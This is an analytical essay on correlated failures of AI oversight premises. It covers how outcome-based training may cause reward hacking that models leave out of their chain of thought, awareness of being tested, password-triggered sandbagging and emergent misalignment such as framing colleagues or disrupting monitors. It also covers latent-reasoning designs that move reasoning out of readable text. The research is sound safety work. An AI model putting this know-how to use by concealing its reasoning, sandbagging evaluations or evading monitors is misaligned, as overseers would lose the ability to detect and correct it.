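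In a rough comparison with these ranges for safety equipment, the invented example is extreme, since 80% of each premise's failures happen when the change does. But engineers design such equipment to prevent shared failures, whereas the four premises all concern the same models, built by the same companies. Even a modest $\beta$ would matter. With four premises that each fail 20% of the time, a $\beta$ of 10% gives a 2.1% chance that all four fail, which is 13 times the independent figure. A $\beta$ of 1% still more than doubles the independent figure.

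Unlike the worked example, the beta-factor model cannot represent a shared cause that defeats only some components. In the worked example, each premise has a one-in-five chance of surviving the change, so adding safeguards of the same kind would keep reducing the chance of total failure, but slowly. Beyond the first few, each would cut that chance by about a fifth, compared with four-fifths if the safeguards were independent. Eight such safeguards would all fail 3.4% of the time, compared with fewer than three times in a million under independence. If the change were certain to defeat every safeguard, no number of them could bring the chance of total failure below the chance of the change.

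When safeguards decide by majority vote, adding more of them can make the decision less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee describe a case in which 60% of programmers would write a program that fails on certain inputs. A single program has a 40% chance of being right on those inputs, but a majority vote becomes more likely to be wrong as more programs are added. A panel of AI monitors that decided by majority would have the same weakness against any kind of misbehaviour that fools most monitors.

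Improving safeguards one at a time doesn't necessarily make them more independent either. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. This could happen in AI if every company repaired its safeguards against the same published list of attacks. Each safeguard would then fail less often, but a larger share of the remaining failures would come from attacks that no safeguard on the market could stop.

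Rausand warns that the model keeps the total failure rate fixed, so an engineer who lowers $\beta$ to represent a protective measure automatically raises the independent failure rate. In reality, a measure that removes a shared cause lowers the total. The table above similarly holds each premise's chance of failure at 20% in every column. Comparing the columns correctly shows the error from ignoring dependence, but it would be misleading as a way to judge a measure that makes the change itself less likely.

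### How much depends on the invented numbers

The example arguably assumes its conclusion, since a change that raises the chance of failure from 5% to 80% is bound to matter. The next table therefore varies the inputs. The first three rows weaken the effect of the change but keep both its probability and each premise's overall chance of failure at 20%. The last row restores the full effect and makes the change less likely.

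| Chance of the change | Failure chance with / without it | All four fail, if independent | All four fail, with the cause | Second fails, given one has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% / 5% | 0.16% | 8.2% | 65% |
| 20% | 50% / 12.5% | 0.16% | 1.3% | 31% |
| 20% | 30% / 17.5% | 0.16% | 0.24% | 21% |
| 5% | 80% / 5% | 0.006% | 2.0% | 39% |

If a weak cause raises each premise's chance of failure only from 17.5% to 30%, all four premises are about 1.5 times as likely to fail together as the independent estimate implies. That difference would change few decisions. One failure would barely change the other premises' chances of failing, and the effective number of premises would be 3.8 out of 4. Anyone who expects current changes in AI to affect the premises this weakly can keep treating them as independent.

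The strength of the cause matters so much because its effect compounds across the premises. When joint failure is a serious risk, its probability is close to $qa^4$, where $q$ is the chance of the change and $a$ is the chance that each premise fails if the change happens. Halving $q$ halves the risk, while halving $a$ from 80% to 40% divides it by about 16. It is therefore most valuable to know how likely each premise is to fail if the change happens, and people can study that before they know whether it will happen.

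In the last row, where the common cause is rare but strong, the premises all fail together 2.0% of the time. That is only a quarter of the risk in the first row, although it is 350 times the independent estimate, compared with 51 times in the first row. The ratio is so large because the independent estimate is so small, and the 2.0% is the figure that matters for decisions. The effective number of premises is also misleading in this row. It comes to about 2.0, but two independent premises that each failed 8.75% of the time, the overall rate in this row, would both fail 0.8% of the time, which is less than half the true figure. The formula describes how much the average outcome varies, and it can miss the rare case in which every premise fails.

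Even people who see no common cause have reason to doubt the 0.16% estimate. Suppose they assign a 1% chance to some change they haven't thought of, one that would give each premise an 80% chance of failing. That possibility alone contributes 0.4 percentage points to the probability that all the premises fail together, more than twice the independent estimate. A very low probability of joint failure requires near certainty that no strong common cause exists, and analysts rarely have grounds for that.

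### Chains of claims that look too unlikely

Ignoring dependence can also make people dismiss an argument too quickly. An argument may need all of its claims to be true, just as a strategy may need all of its premises to hold. If the claims tend to be true together, multiplying their separate probabilities makes the conclusion look less likely than it is. In the worked example, this method gave 41% when the true probability was 65%.

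Yudkowsky named one version of this error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a wiki article, illustrates it with a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's numbers, he then had at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

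Yudkowsky grants that a low estimate in advance may have been reasonable. Silver's likelier mistake was assuming that a candidate who had survived four stages would still face even odds at the fifth. Surviving them would have been strong evidence that the general picture behind the forecast was wrong. Yudkowsky adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, so splitting an event into enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. He recommends abandoning the method entirely.

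Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses it anyway, with more care than usual. He estimates the risk of catastrophe by 2070 from six claims:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or hacking (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
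3. Systems that would never seek power against their designers' intentions are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

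The product is about 5%. Each percentage is conditional on all the earlier claims being true. Multiplying them is correct however strongly the claims depend on one another, because the percentages already reflect that dependence. Carlsmith says, for instance, that his figure for the fourth claim is much higher than it would be if he didn't assume the second and third.

The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier claims came true, and so treat the claims as less correlated than they are. In the worked example, the first premise has a 20% chance of failing, and the next three have chances of 65%, 79% and 80%, each given that the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying these gives an 8.2% chance that all four fail. Someone who saw that the premises were linked, but raised the last three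 figures only to 40%, 50% and 50%, would get 2%, about a quarter of the correct figure.

As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three claims and again got about 5%, though he had made the two sets of numbers consistent and doubted that the exercise removed much bias. Low and high guesses for the six claims gave results from about 1% to 40%. He also notes that catastrophe could happen without all six being true, so 5% is a lower bound on his own numbers. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a published critique, had agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure much too low.

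Yudkowsky's advice to abandon the method goes too far. Some events do need many things to happen, and, as Carlsmith points out, a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly can overlook that. The joint failure of the alignment premises is also a chain of four claims, so a sceptic who multiplies four 20% chances together and dismisses the result has committed the multiple-stage fallacy. An estimate built around a specific cause avoids the hardest part of the conditioning, which is imagining a world where three premises have failed for unstated reasons and then guessing about the fourth. The forecaster instead judges how likely a particular change is, and how likely each premise is to hold with and without it.

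## How could training on long tasks by outcome weaken all four premises?

Outcome-based training is an obvious candidate for a common cause because developers have strong commercial reasons to do more of it. They want to sell agents that can finish a day's work unaided, and a direct way to build one is to let a model attempt whole jobs and reward it when the result is good. This could weaken continuity, elicitation, monitorability and generalization together through a series of links between the reward and each premise. Experiments have shown some of these links, others are inferred from how the training works or from results in a similar setting, and a few are still conjectures.

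### One score for a whole task

The version of the method in Yan and Hewitt (2026), *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, makes the mechanism easy to see. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at a task $q$. In attempt $i$ it writes some reasoning $c_i$ and then an output $o_i$, and a grader gives the output a reward $R_i$. Training compares each reward with the average for the group:

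$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

It then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_i, o_i \mid q)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(c_i, o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model produces reasoning $c_i$ and output $o_i$ given $q$, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. Training makes all of an attempt's reasoning and output more probable if the attempt scores above average, and less probable if it scores below.

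The reasoning $c_i$ appears in the part of the formula that training strengthens, but it has no direct effect on the reward. Training therefore strengthens clear and garbled reasoning equally if they lead to equally good outputs. This helps monitoring, because a model can write a thought in its reasoning without losing reward, even if it would lose reward for putting the same thought in its answer. But the formula also does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues point out that earlier methods trained models almost entirely on text that people had written or rated, which pulled the models towards human language. Outcome-based training has no such pull, and they cite earlier experiments in which models trained this way drifted away from legible English.

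Longer tasks make two aspects of this worse. $A_i$ is a single number, so if an agent takes thousands of steps to reach a good result, training strengthens all of them, including any improper shortcuts. Graders for long tasks are also harder to write, because a week of work on a company's software doesn't have one right answer as a sum does. Yan and Hewitt argue that perfect checking is infeasible in complex environments. A reward that differs from what the developer wanted is misspecified, and a model that earns reward by exploiting the difference is reward hacking. We can reasonably infer that longer tasks will bring more of both.

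### Reasoning that omits what training taught

Yan and Hewitt tested what a monitor can see when the reward is wrong. They took three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and trained two copies of each on three tasks. One copy's reward matched its instructions. The other copy's reward conflicted with them:

- When the instructions set a word limit, the faulty reward paid only for answers that exceeded it.
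- When the model had to judge two equally good responses fairly, the faulty reward paid it to favour Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude.
- When the model had to write a program that passed every test, the faulty reward paid only for programs that passed some tests and failed others.

A separate model then acted as the monitor. It read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the first model was pursuing some other aim.

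The copies with the faulty reward hacked it in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the other copies. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the word-limit task, a model could reason mainly about how to stay within the limit and then write three times the permitted length.

Yan and Hewitt also score the monitor by multiplying the share of attempts it flags from copies with the faulty reward by the share it correctly leaves unflagged from the other copies. A perfect monitor would score 1, and one that flagged attempts by coin toss would score 0.25. The monitor averaged 0.17 because it rarely flagged anything. A weaker monitor averaged 0.05, so the stronger one did better, but only where the text contained something to find.

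The reasoning influenced the output, though not in a way the monitor recognised. On the word-limit task, Yan and Hewitt gave an untrained model the reasoning that a hacking copy had written and let it produce the answer. The untrained model broke the limit in at least 85% of cases.

This shows that, on short tasks, a faulty reward can teach a model a behaviour that its reasoning does not reveal. It doesn't show that a model's transparency can start out good and then decay, because the monitor's scores were low throughout training. Each attempt was also limited to about 8,000 tokens, far fewer than a long agentic job would need, and the faulty rewards were more perverse than most real mistakes.

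Applying the result to dangerous behaviour also requires care. Korbak and colleagues distinguish models that reason in text because the task is too hard to do otherwise from models that do so out of habit. Writing too many words takes little working memory, so a model would state its intention to do so only out of habit. Stealing its own parameters unnoticed would probably take long planning, some of which the model would have to write out. Korbak and colleagues warn that even then, the written part might look harmless.

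### Pressure on the reasoning itself

In that experiment, no grader saw the reasoning. Developers can do further damage by grading it. Yan and Hewitt cite five earlier studies as evidence that training a model against a monitor can make its reasoning harder to monitor.

Leading developers have mostly tried to avoid this, but some have done it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found a similar fault in its own training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, about 1.5% of attempts were scored by graders that could see the reasoning.

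OpenAI concluded that the grading had probably done no substantial harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a broad measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised.

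The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a misaligned goal in one affected attempt in a thousand, and the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn not to mention the goal without changing the broad measure. The review puts the chance of something like this at roughly 3% and adds that the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. Developers would mainly lose evidence of what the model wanted, which they might have noticed before it did anything.

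Reward can also affect reasoning that no grader sees, an effect researchers call spill-over. Schulz describes two ways this can happen. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. Some content also tends to appear in both, so penalising it in the output makes it rarer in the reasoning. Experiments have shown that penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output can remove the topic from its reasoning while the cheating continues. It is unclear whether this could lead models to reason in a hidden code. Redwood Research's review suggests that spill-over could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

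Keeping a model's language close to what it was before reinforcement learning may not be enough to keep its reasoning informative. A common penalty does this by discouraging large changes in the model's word probabilities. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that with a stronger penalty, a model with 32 billion parameters more often cheated on programming tasks without saying so in its reasoning. Reasoning can apparently stay in ordinary language and still omit important information. This evidence is only suggestive, because they studied the effect in few models.

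### Large training runs with little measured harm

The best evidence that outcome-based training need not destroy monitorability comes from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the paper "Monitoring Monitorability", describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change a detail of the task and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Others test whether the reasoning reveals the steps the model took or predicts misbehaviour such as reward hacking.

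OpenAI applied the suite at successive stages of two of its leading reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs.

Google DeepMind found something similar with a different measure. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both. The method measures how clear reasoning is by default, so the researchers recommend using it alongside tests with deliberately evasive models.

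These findings are compatible with Yan and Hewitt's. OpenAI measured how much a model's reasoning reveals across many kinds of behaviour, while Yan and Hewitt looked only at behaviours that a faulty reward had directly taught. A model's reasoning could reveal most of its thinking but omit one habit that training had made automatic. This would be a problem for oversight, because the good average would encourage developers to trust the monitor even though it would miss that habit.

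OpenAI notes that two runs are only two data points and that much larger runs might still do harm, though that is conjecture. A separate experiment gives some reason for concern, since it found that a large model that reasons briefly can be harder to monitor than an equally capable small model that reasons at length. Using the small model takes extra computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax", and companies under commercial pressure may not want to accept it. A model that did most of its reasoning in internal states would give a monitor even less to read.

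### Learning to recognise tests

A model that has scored well on a vast number of graded tasks has had much practice working out what earns a high score. Noticing that a situation is artificial could help with this, so one would expect outcome-based training to increase evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models mentioned tests more as reinforcement learning went on. The increase was large even in training aimed only at capability. The explanation offered here for that increase is an inference rather than an experimental result.

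Measurements of evaluation awareness vary widely. *SayDo* (2026) studied models that control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, that reasoning suggested they suspected a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes, but in only 6% of episodes where they acted and saw the results. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in its environments, leading models almost never mentioned being tested, but it warns that models may be aware of a test without saying so.

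That warning is well founded. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives figures that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) obtained for two versions of Anthropic's Claude:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The two rates were nearly equal for the older version, but for the newer one the first was about twenty times the second. Someone who read only what the models volunteered would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling when it was rising. The question itself may have made the models more suspicious, but that would apply to both versions.

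Anthropic found a similar gap by examining internal activations. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reports in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview showed unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5% and spoken awareness at a rate of 0.8%.

Awareness of being tested matters if it changes what a model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI checked this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as it worked. When they removed thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

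Other results are weaker. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study of open models in which spoken awareness of being tested had little effect on behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but this is a correlation. In one episode, a model guessed that it was in a simulation where the right answer might be to refuse, but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

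All these results concern how models behave, while the elicitation premise is about what they can do. A capability test would understate a model's ability only if the model both recognised the test and hid its ability. Outcome-based training seems, if anything, to discourage this, because it rewards high scores. When UK AISI searched the records of its past tests of many models, it found some evaluation awareness but no evidence of sandbagging. It is still a conjecture that ordinary models would deliberately fail tests they recognise. This would become more plausible if training also taught models that high scores on certain tests lead to restrictions or retraining.

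### Could testers find a model that hides its abilities?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AISI exercise to find out whether testers could catch sandbagging. A red team of researchers prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, though some had harmless quirks that might look suspicious. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

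The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. Training helped it find the sandbagger it had missed, but it still got only two of the five right, which is worse than guessing.

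The researchers examined ten detection methods, some of them after the game had ended. Methods that used only the models' visible behaviour did worst. Probes that read internal activations were more promising, but they raised false alarms about honest models.

When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test in question, its full performance returned every time. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is encouraging for developers who only want to know what a model can do, because they can train every model this way without knowing which ones are sandbagging. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

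The exercise may overstate some difficulties of dealing with sandbagging and understate others. The red team directly trained the models to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might reveal this in its chain of thought, but it might also resist the remedy better than a model with a password. The exercise was also limited to two sandbagging models from the same base model and to tests with clear right answers.

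This remedy is especially hard to apply to long tasks. UK AISI notes that testers may be unable to demonstrate perfect performance on messy, open-ended work. Testers also need permission to train the model, which companies don't always give to outsiders. We therefore infer from the exercise that elicitation will be harder for the abilities that training on long tasks is meant to produce.

### When cheating spreads

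The generalization premise can fail through goal misgeneralization. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, but nobody could have told the difference until the coin moved.

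Reward hacking may also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. In November 2025, Anthropic reported producing this effect with tasks from its own reinforcement learning. The researchers told models about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the instructions or by first training them on invented documents about the cheats. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded successful cheating. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests, including some that gave them a chance to disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague.

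Preventing the cheating, safety training on varied situations, and inoculation prompting each reduced the wider misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable. The model still learns the cheat, but it has less reason to associate cheating with defying the people it works for.

Golechha and colleagues at UK AISI tried to reproduce the result with open models, because outsiders can't access Claude's parameters or Anthropic's training tasks. They used two versions of Olmo 3, a model whose training process is fully public, and two of OpenAI's open models. When the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When the models knew the cheats only from documents, only the two Olmo models learned to use them.

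The cheating was easy to reproduce, but the wider misbehaviour was not. The Olmo models that learned from documents had average rates of misaligned behaviour between about 6% and 13% across the tests. Most of that came from one test, in which a model framed a colleague in up to 65% of cases. Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, also made two of the four models more misaligned, which Anthropic had not found in its experiment. Some of the effect may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than being rewarded for it.

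The remedies may also work less well than they appear to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure computer code and ordinary helpful conversations. On a standard set of questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when up to 90% of its training examples were insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled the code, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation did not fully remove the problem.

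Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. The models looked well behaved until a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, and even one with the opposite meaning could bring the misbehaviour back. The effect was smaller but still present when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how developers use the technique.

These were fine-tuning experiments, in which models copied examples, so they don't directly show what reinforcement learning would do. If the result carries over, though, the problem would be especially serious for agents. Much of the use of an agent trained on programming tasks will be for programming, where the cues that trigger the misbehaviour are most common. A safety test in the form of an ordinary conversation would contain few of those cues, so it would be least informative about the situations in which people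 rely on the agent most.

### Trends that belong to the old method

The link to the continuity premise is a conjecture, and it depends more on the amount of outcome-based training than on any fault in the reward. If developers start putting computation into a different kind of training, the trends that forecasters extrapolate from earlier models may no longer apply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer always spends 100 units of computation on pre-training, and that reinforcement learning takes 1 unit in the first model, 10 in the second and 100 in the third. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 15 points to a test score. The total goes from 101 units to 110 and then to 200:

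| Model | Reinforcement learning | Total computation | Gain in score | Gain the old trend predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 101 | – | – |
| Second | 10 | 110 | 15 points | 0.7 points |
| Third | 100 | 200 | 15 points | 5.2 points |

The last column assumes that scores used to rise by 20 points for every tenfold increase in total computation. The second model looks like a sudden jump when scores are plotted against total computation, but progress is smooth when they are plotted against the computation used for reinforcement learning alone.

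The easy gains would also end quickly. The next tenfold increase would raise the total from 200 units to 1,100, so the developer would need closer to the usual increase in resources for further progress. The change might therefore produce a burst of fast progress and then a return to a steadier trend. A burst in programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check, might be narrow enough to fit Google DeepMind's version of the continuity premise, but a burst in planning, persuasion and research at the same time would be too broad.

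The same caution applies to extrapolating safety trends. OpenAI found that monitorability held steady over a particular range of reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show it would hold steady with a hundred times as much.

### Shared causes and coincidences

To separate shared causes from coincidences, imagine that developers did just as much training on long tasks but with rewards that were always right. Some of the links would disappear and others would not:

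| Link | Evidence | Would it remain if rewards were always right? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning omits a bad behaviour that training taught | Shown on short tasks, inferred for long ones | No |
| Training on outputs changes the reasoning | Shown | Yes |
| Training makes models mention tests more | Shown | Probably |
| Models use awareness of tests to hide abilities | Conjectured | Unclear |
| Learned cheating spreads to other misbehaviour | Shown, but inconsistently | No |
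| Capability trends break when the training method changes | Conjectured | Yes |

Monitorability and generalization have the clearest common cause. Both start to weaken when a model learns to exploit a faulty reward, and training on long tasks probably makes faulty rewards more common. A developer who improved the graders would protect both premises.

A common cause still doesn't guarantee that the two failures will occur in the same model. Golechha and colleagues observed both in their experiments, but suspect that one may have limited the other. The stronger penalty on changes in language led to more cheating that the reasoning didn't mention, and possibly to less misbehaviour elsewhere. They tentatively suggest that a model that cheats without thinking about it has memorised a trick, and so learns less about being a cheat in general. If so, the covariance between the two failures could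 sometimes be negative.

Monitorability and elicitation are harder to connect. Claude Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests but mentioned them unprompted less often, as we would expect if both premises had weakened together. But a comparison of two models can't show that one process caused both changes. Mentions might have fallen because Opus 4.6's reasoning was accidentally exposed to its reward, because of spill-over, or because of some unrelated change in how the model writes. Better recognition of tests might come with greater capability, whatever the training method.

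The continuity premise is connected to the other three mainly through scale. If a developer greatly increased its outcome-based training, abilities might rise faster than expected, and the training might also go beyond the range in which anyone had measured monitorability. Better graders would not prevent the faster rise in abilities, because faulty rewards would not be its cause.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts to identify more than twenty ways people could lose the ability to oversee AI. Jordan Taylor, the lead author, wants researchers to investigate which monitoring methods are likely to fail at the same time for the same reasons. For outcome-based training, researchers would need to vary the accuracy of the reward and the amount of training separately, because experiments so far support a common cause for two of the premises much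 better than for all four.

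## What can still be checked when reasoning moves out of readable text?

Outcome-based training can make a model's written reasoning less informative, but overseers can still read it. Several newer designs let models reason at length in their internal numerical states instead, which is called latent reasoning. If developers adopt these designs, overseers will need other methods to find out what a model is doing. Early experiments give some idea of how well these methods work.

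### Why hard problems force a transformer to write

An ordinary transformer has to carry out long reasoning through its text when each step needs the result of the one before. Each layer can do a vast number of calculations in parallel, but one pass through, say, 64 layers has room for only a limited number of dependent steps, and results from the top layer can return to the bottom only as written tokens.

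Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, relate this to complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computing a problem needs. Earlier work showed that transformers of limited depth are strongly limited in what they can solve without a chain of thought. Theorists also widely believe that for some problems, no reasonable amount of parallel computation can replace a long sequence of steps. One such problem is planning a series of actions whose results are partly random, so a model would probably struggle to make an elaborate plan in a single pass. However, these results are about what happens as problems grow, so we can't use them to work out how elaborate a plan a model with 64 layers could make.

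### Designs that bypass the text

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Raschka, who writes books on building language models, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times.

An ordinary model with 64 layers and a looped model that runs 32 layers twice both pass information through 64 layers before producing a token. The looped model stores half as many layer weights (the parameters inside the layers), because the 33rd layer in its sequence is the first one again. This saves memory but not computation, since the hardware still runs 64 layers for every token. Running the 32 layers eight times would give a sequence of 256 layers with no extra weights. The ordinary model's developer would have to add and train another 192 layers to reach that depth.

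A looped model still has to write a token after its last loop, which normally limits the hidden part of its reasoning. Sharing a cache between loops removes that limit. Transformers use the cache to save some of their internal results for earlier tokens, so they don't have to compute them again. If loops at different depths share it, an early loop on a new token can read results that a late loop produced on the previous one. Information then passes from late loops to early ones without going through the text, and the hidden chain of steps can grow with every token. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache, but the model performed worse, so they released a version with separate caches.

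Other designs skip the written token. Meta's Coconut feeds the vector, or list of numbers, from the model's top layer back in at the bottom as the next input. Researchers call these vectors continuous thoughts, and a thousand in a row make a hidden chain a thousand times as long as a single pass. A newer design, the full-bandwidth transformer, feeds back both a vector and a written token. Such a model could produce ordinary-looking text while doing some of its reasoning in the vectors, so the text would no longer prove that the reasoning had passed through it.

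A text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until it makes sense. If the model passes only tokens from one revision to the next, people can at least read every draft. Some versions also pass vectors, which people can't read as text.

Vectors can also carry reasoning between sessions or between models. Some agents already keep notes, but in plain text. With a memory made of vectors, a model could repeatedly read a stored result, do more hidden reasoning and store the new result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that neither the model's size nor the length of any one session would then limit the total amount of hidden reasoning. Agents that sent one another vectors instead of written messages could build up long hidden chains in the same way. Redwood Research warns that connecting agents like this may be very easy once a company has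 models that reason in vectors.

### Counting the hidden steps

Opaque serial depth measures how many computing steps a model can chain together without writing anything readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it by treating the model as a circuit, a network of simple operations that each take at most two numbers, and marking the points where the model produces something people can read. The depth is the length of the longest path with no readable point along the way.

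Many circuits can do the same job, so the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without a size limit, a table of every possible input and its answer would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so researchers calculate the depth of a good circuit and report it as an upper bound.

Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. A circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, so a list of 8 takes 3 rounds and a list of $n$ takes $\log_2 n$, rounded up. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, give this estimate for a standard transformer:

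$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, $S$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Suppose $d$ is 8,192, which is $2^{13}$, and $S$ is 131,072, which is $2^{17}$. Each layer then contributes $4 \times 13 + 17 + 17 = 86$ steps, and 64 layers contribute 5,504. Running 32 layers twice gives $2 \times 32 \times 86$, which is also 5,504. With the same $d$ and $S$, other designs compare as follows:

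| Design | Layers stored | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, run once | 64 | 5,504 |
| 32 layers, run twice | 32 | 5,504 |
| 32 layers, run eight times | 32 | 22,016 |
| 64 layers, with 1,000 continuous thoughts | 64 | about 5.5 million |

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no openly released model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Redwood Research estimates that ordinary scaling increases depth by about 22% a year, a rate that doubles it in three or four years. Doubling the number of loops would double depth immediately.

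The result depends on the rules for counting, so depths are comparable only if researchers used the same rules. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the formula gives 1,976 and Redwood Research's detailed calculation gives 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 for the same model, largely because they count fewer kinds of operation as a single step.

The definition of "readable" matters even more. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from material people can understand, has gained no new tokens without a meaning people can understand, and hasn't been trained to use them as a code for something else. Reinforcement learning doesn't change their status, even if it leaves the chain of thought garbled. They chose this deliberately so that a developer can calculate the depth before training begins. But it also means that the models Yan and Hewitt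 taught to break word limits without mentioning it have the same depth as versions that followed the instructions. A low depth implies that long reasoning has to pass through the text, but not that the text will be clear or complete.

The measure can also overstate how much dangerous reasoning a model could hide. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps of the depth come from repeatedly rescaling just 16 numbers at a time, which Redwood Research considers incapable of any dangerous reasoning. The measure also does not count how much hidden work happens in parallel. A large group of agents that exchange vectors might have little more depth than one deep model but do far more computation. Redwood Research therefore suggests also tracking the total computation of any group of models that communicate without readable text.

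### Which premises the designs threaten

The ratings in this table are inferences from how the designs work, not measurements:

| Design | Threat to monitorability | Threat to elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| A few loops | Small | Small, if testers use the same number of loops as customers |
| Many loops, or a shared cache | Potentially large | Larger, because more planning could stay hidden during a test |
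| Continuous thoughts | Large | Testers lose written signs of sandbagging |
| Text diffusion | Depends on whether people can decode what passes between drafts | The same |
| Memories stored as vectors | Large | Tests of a fresh copy miss what its memory would add |
| Messages sent as vectors | Large | Tests of one agent miss what a group can do |

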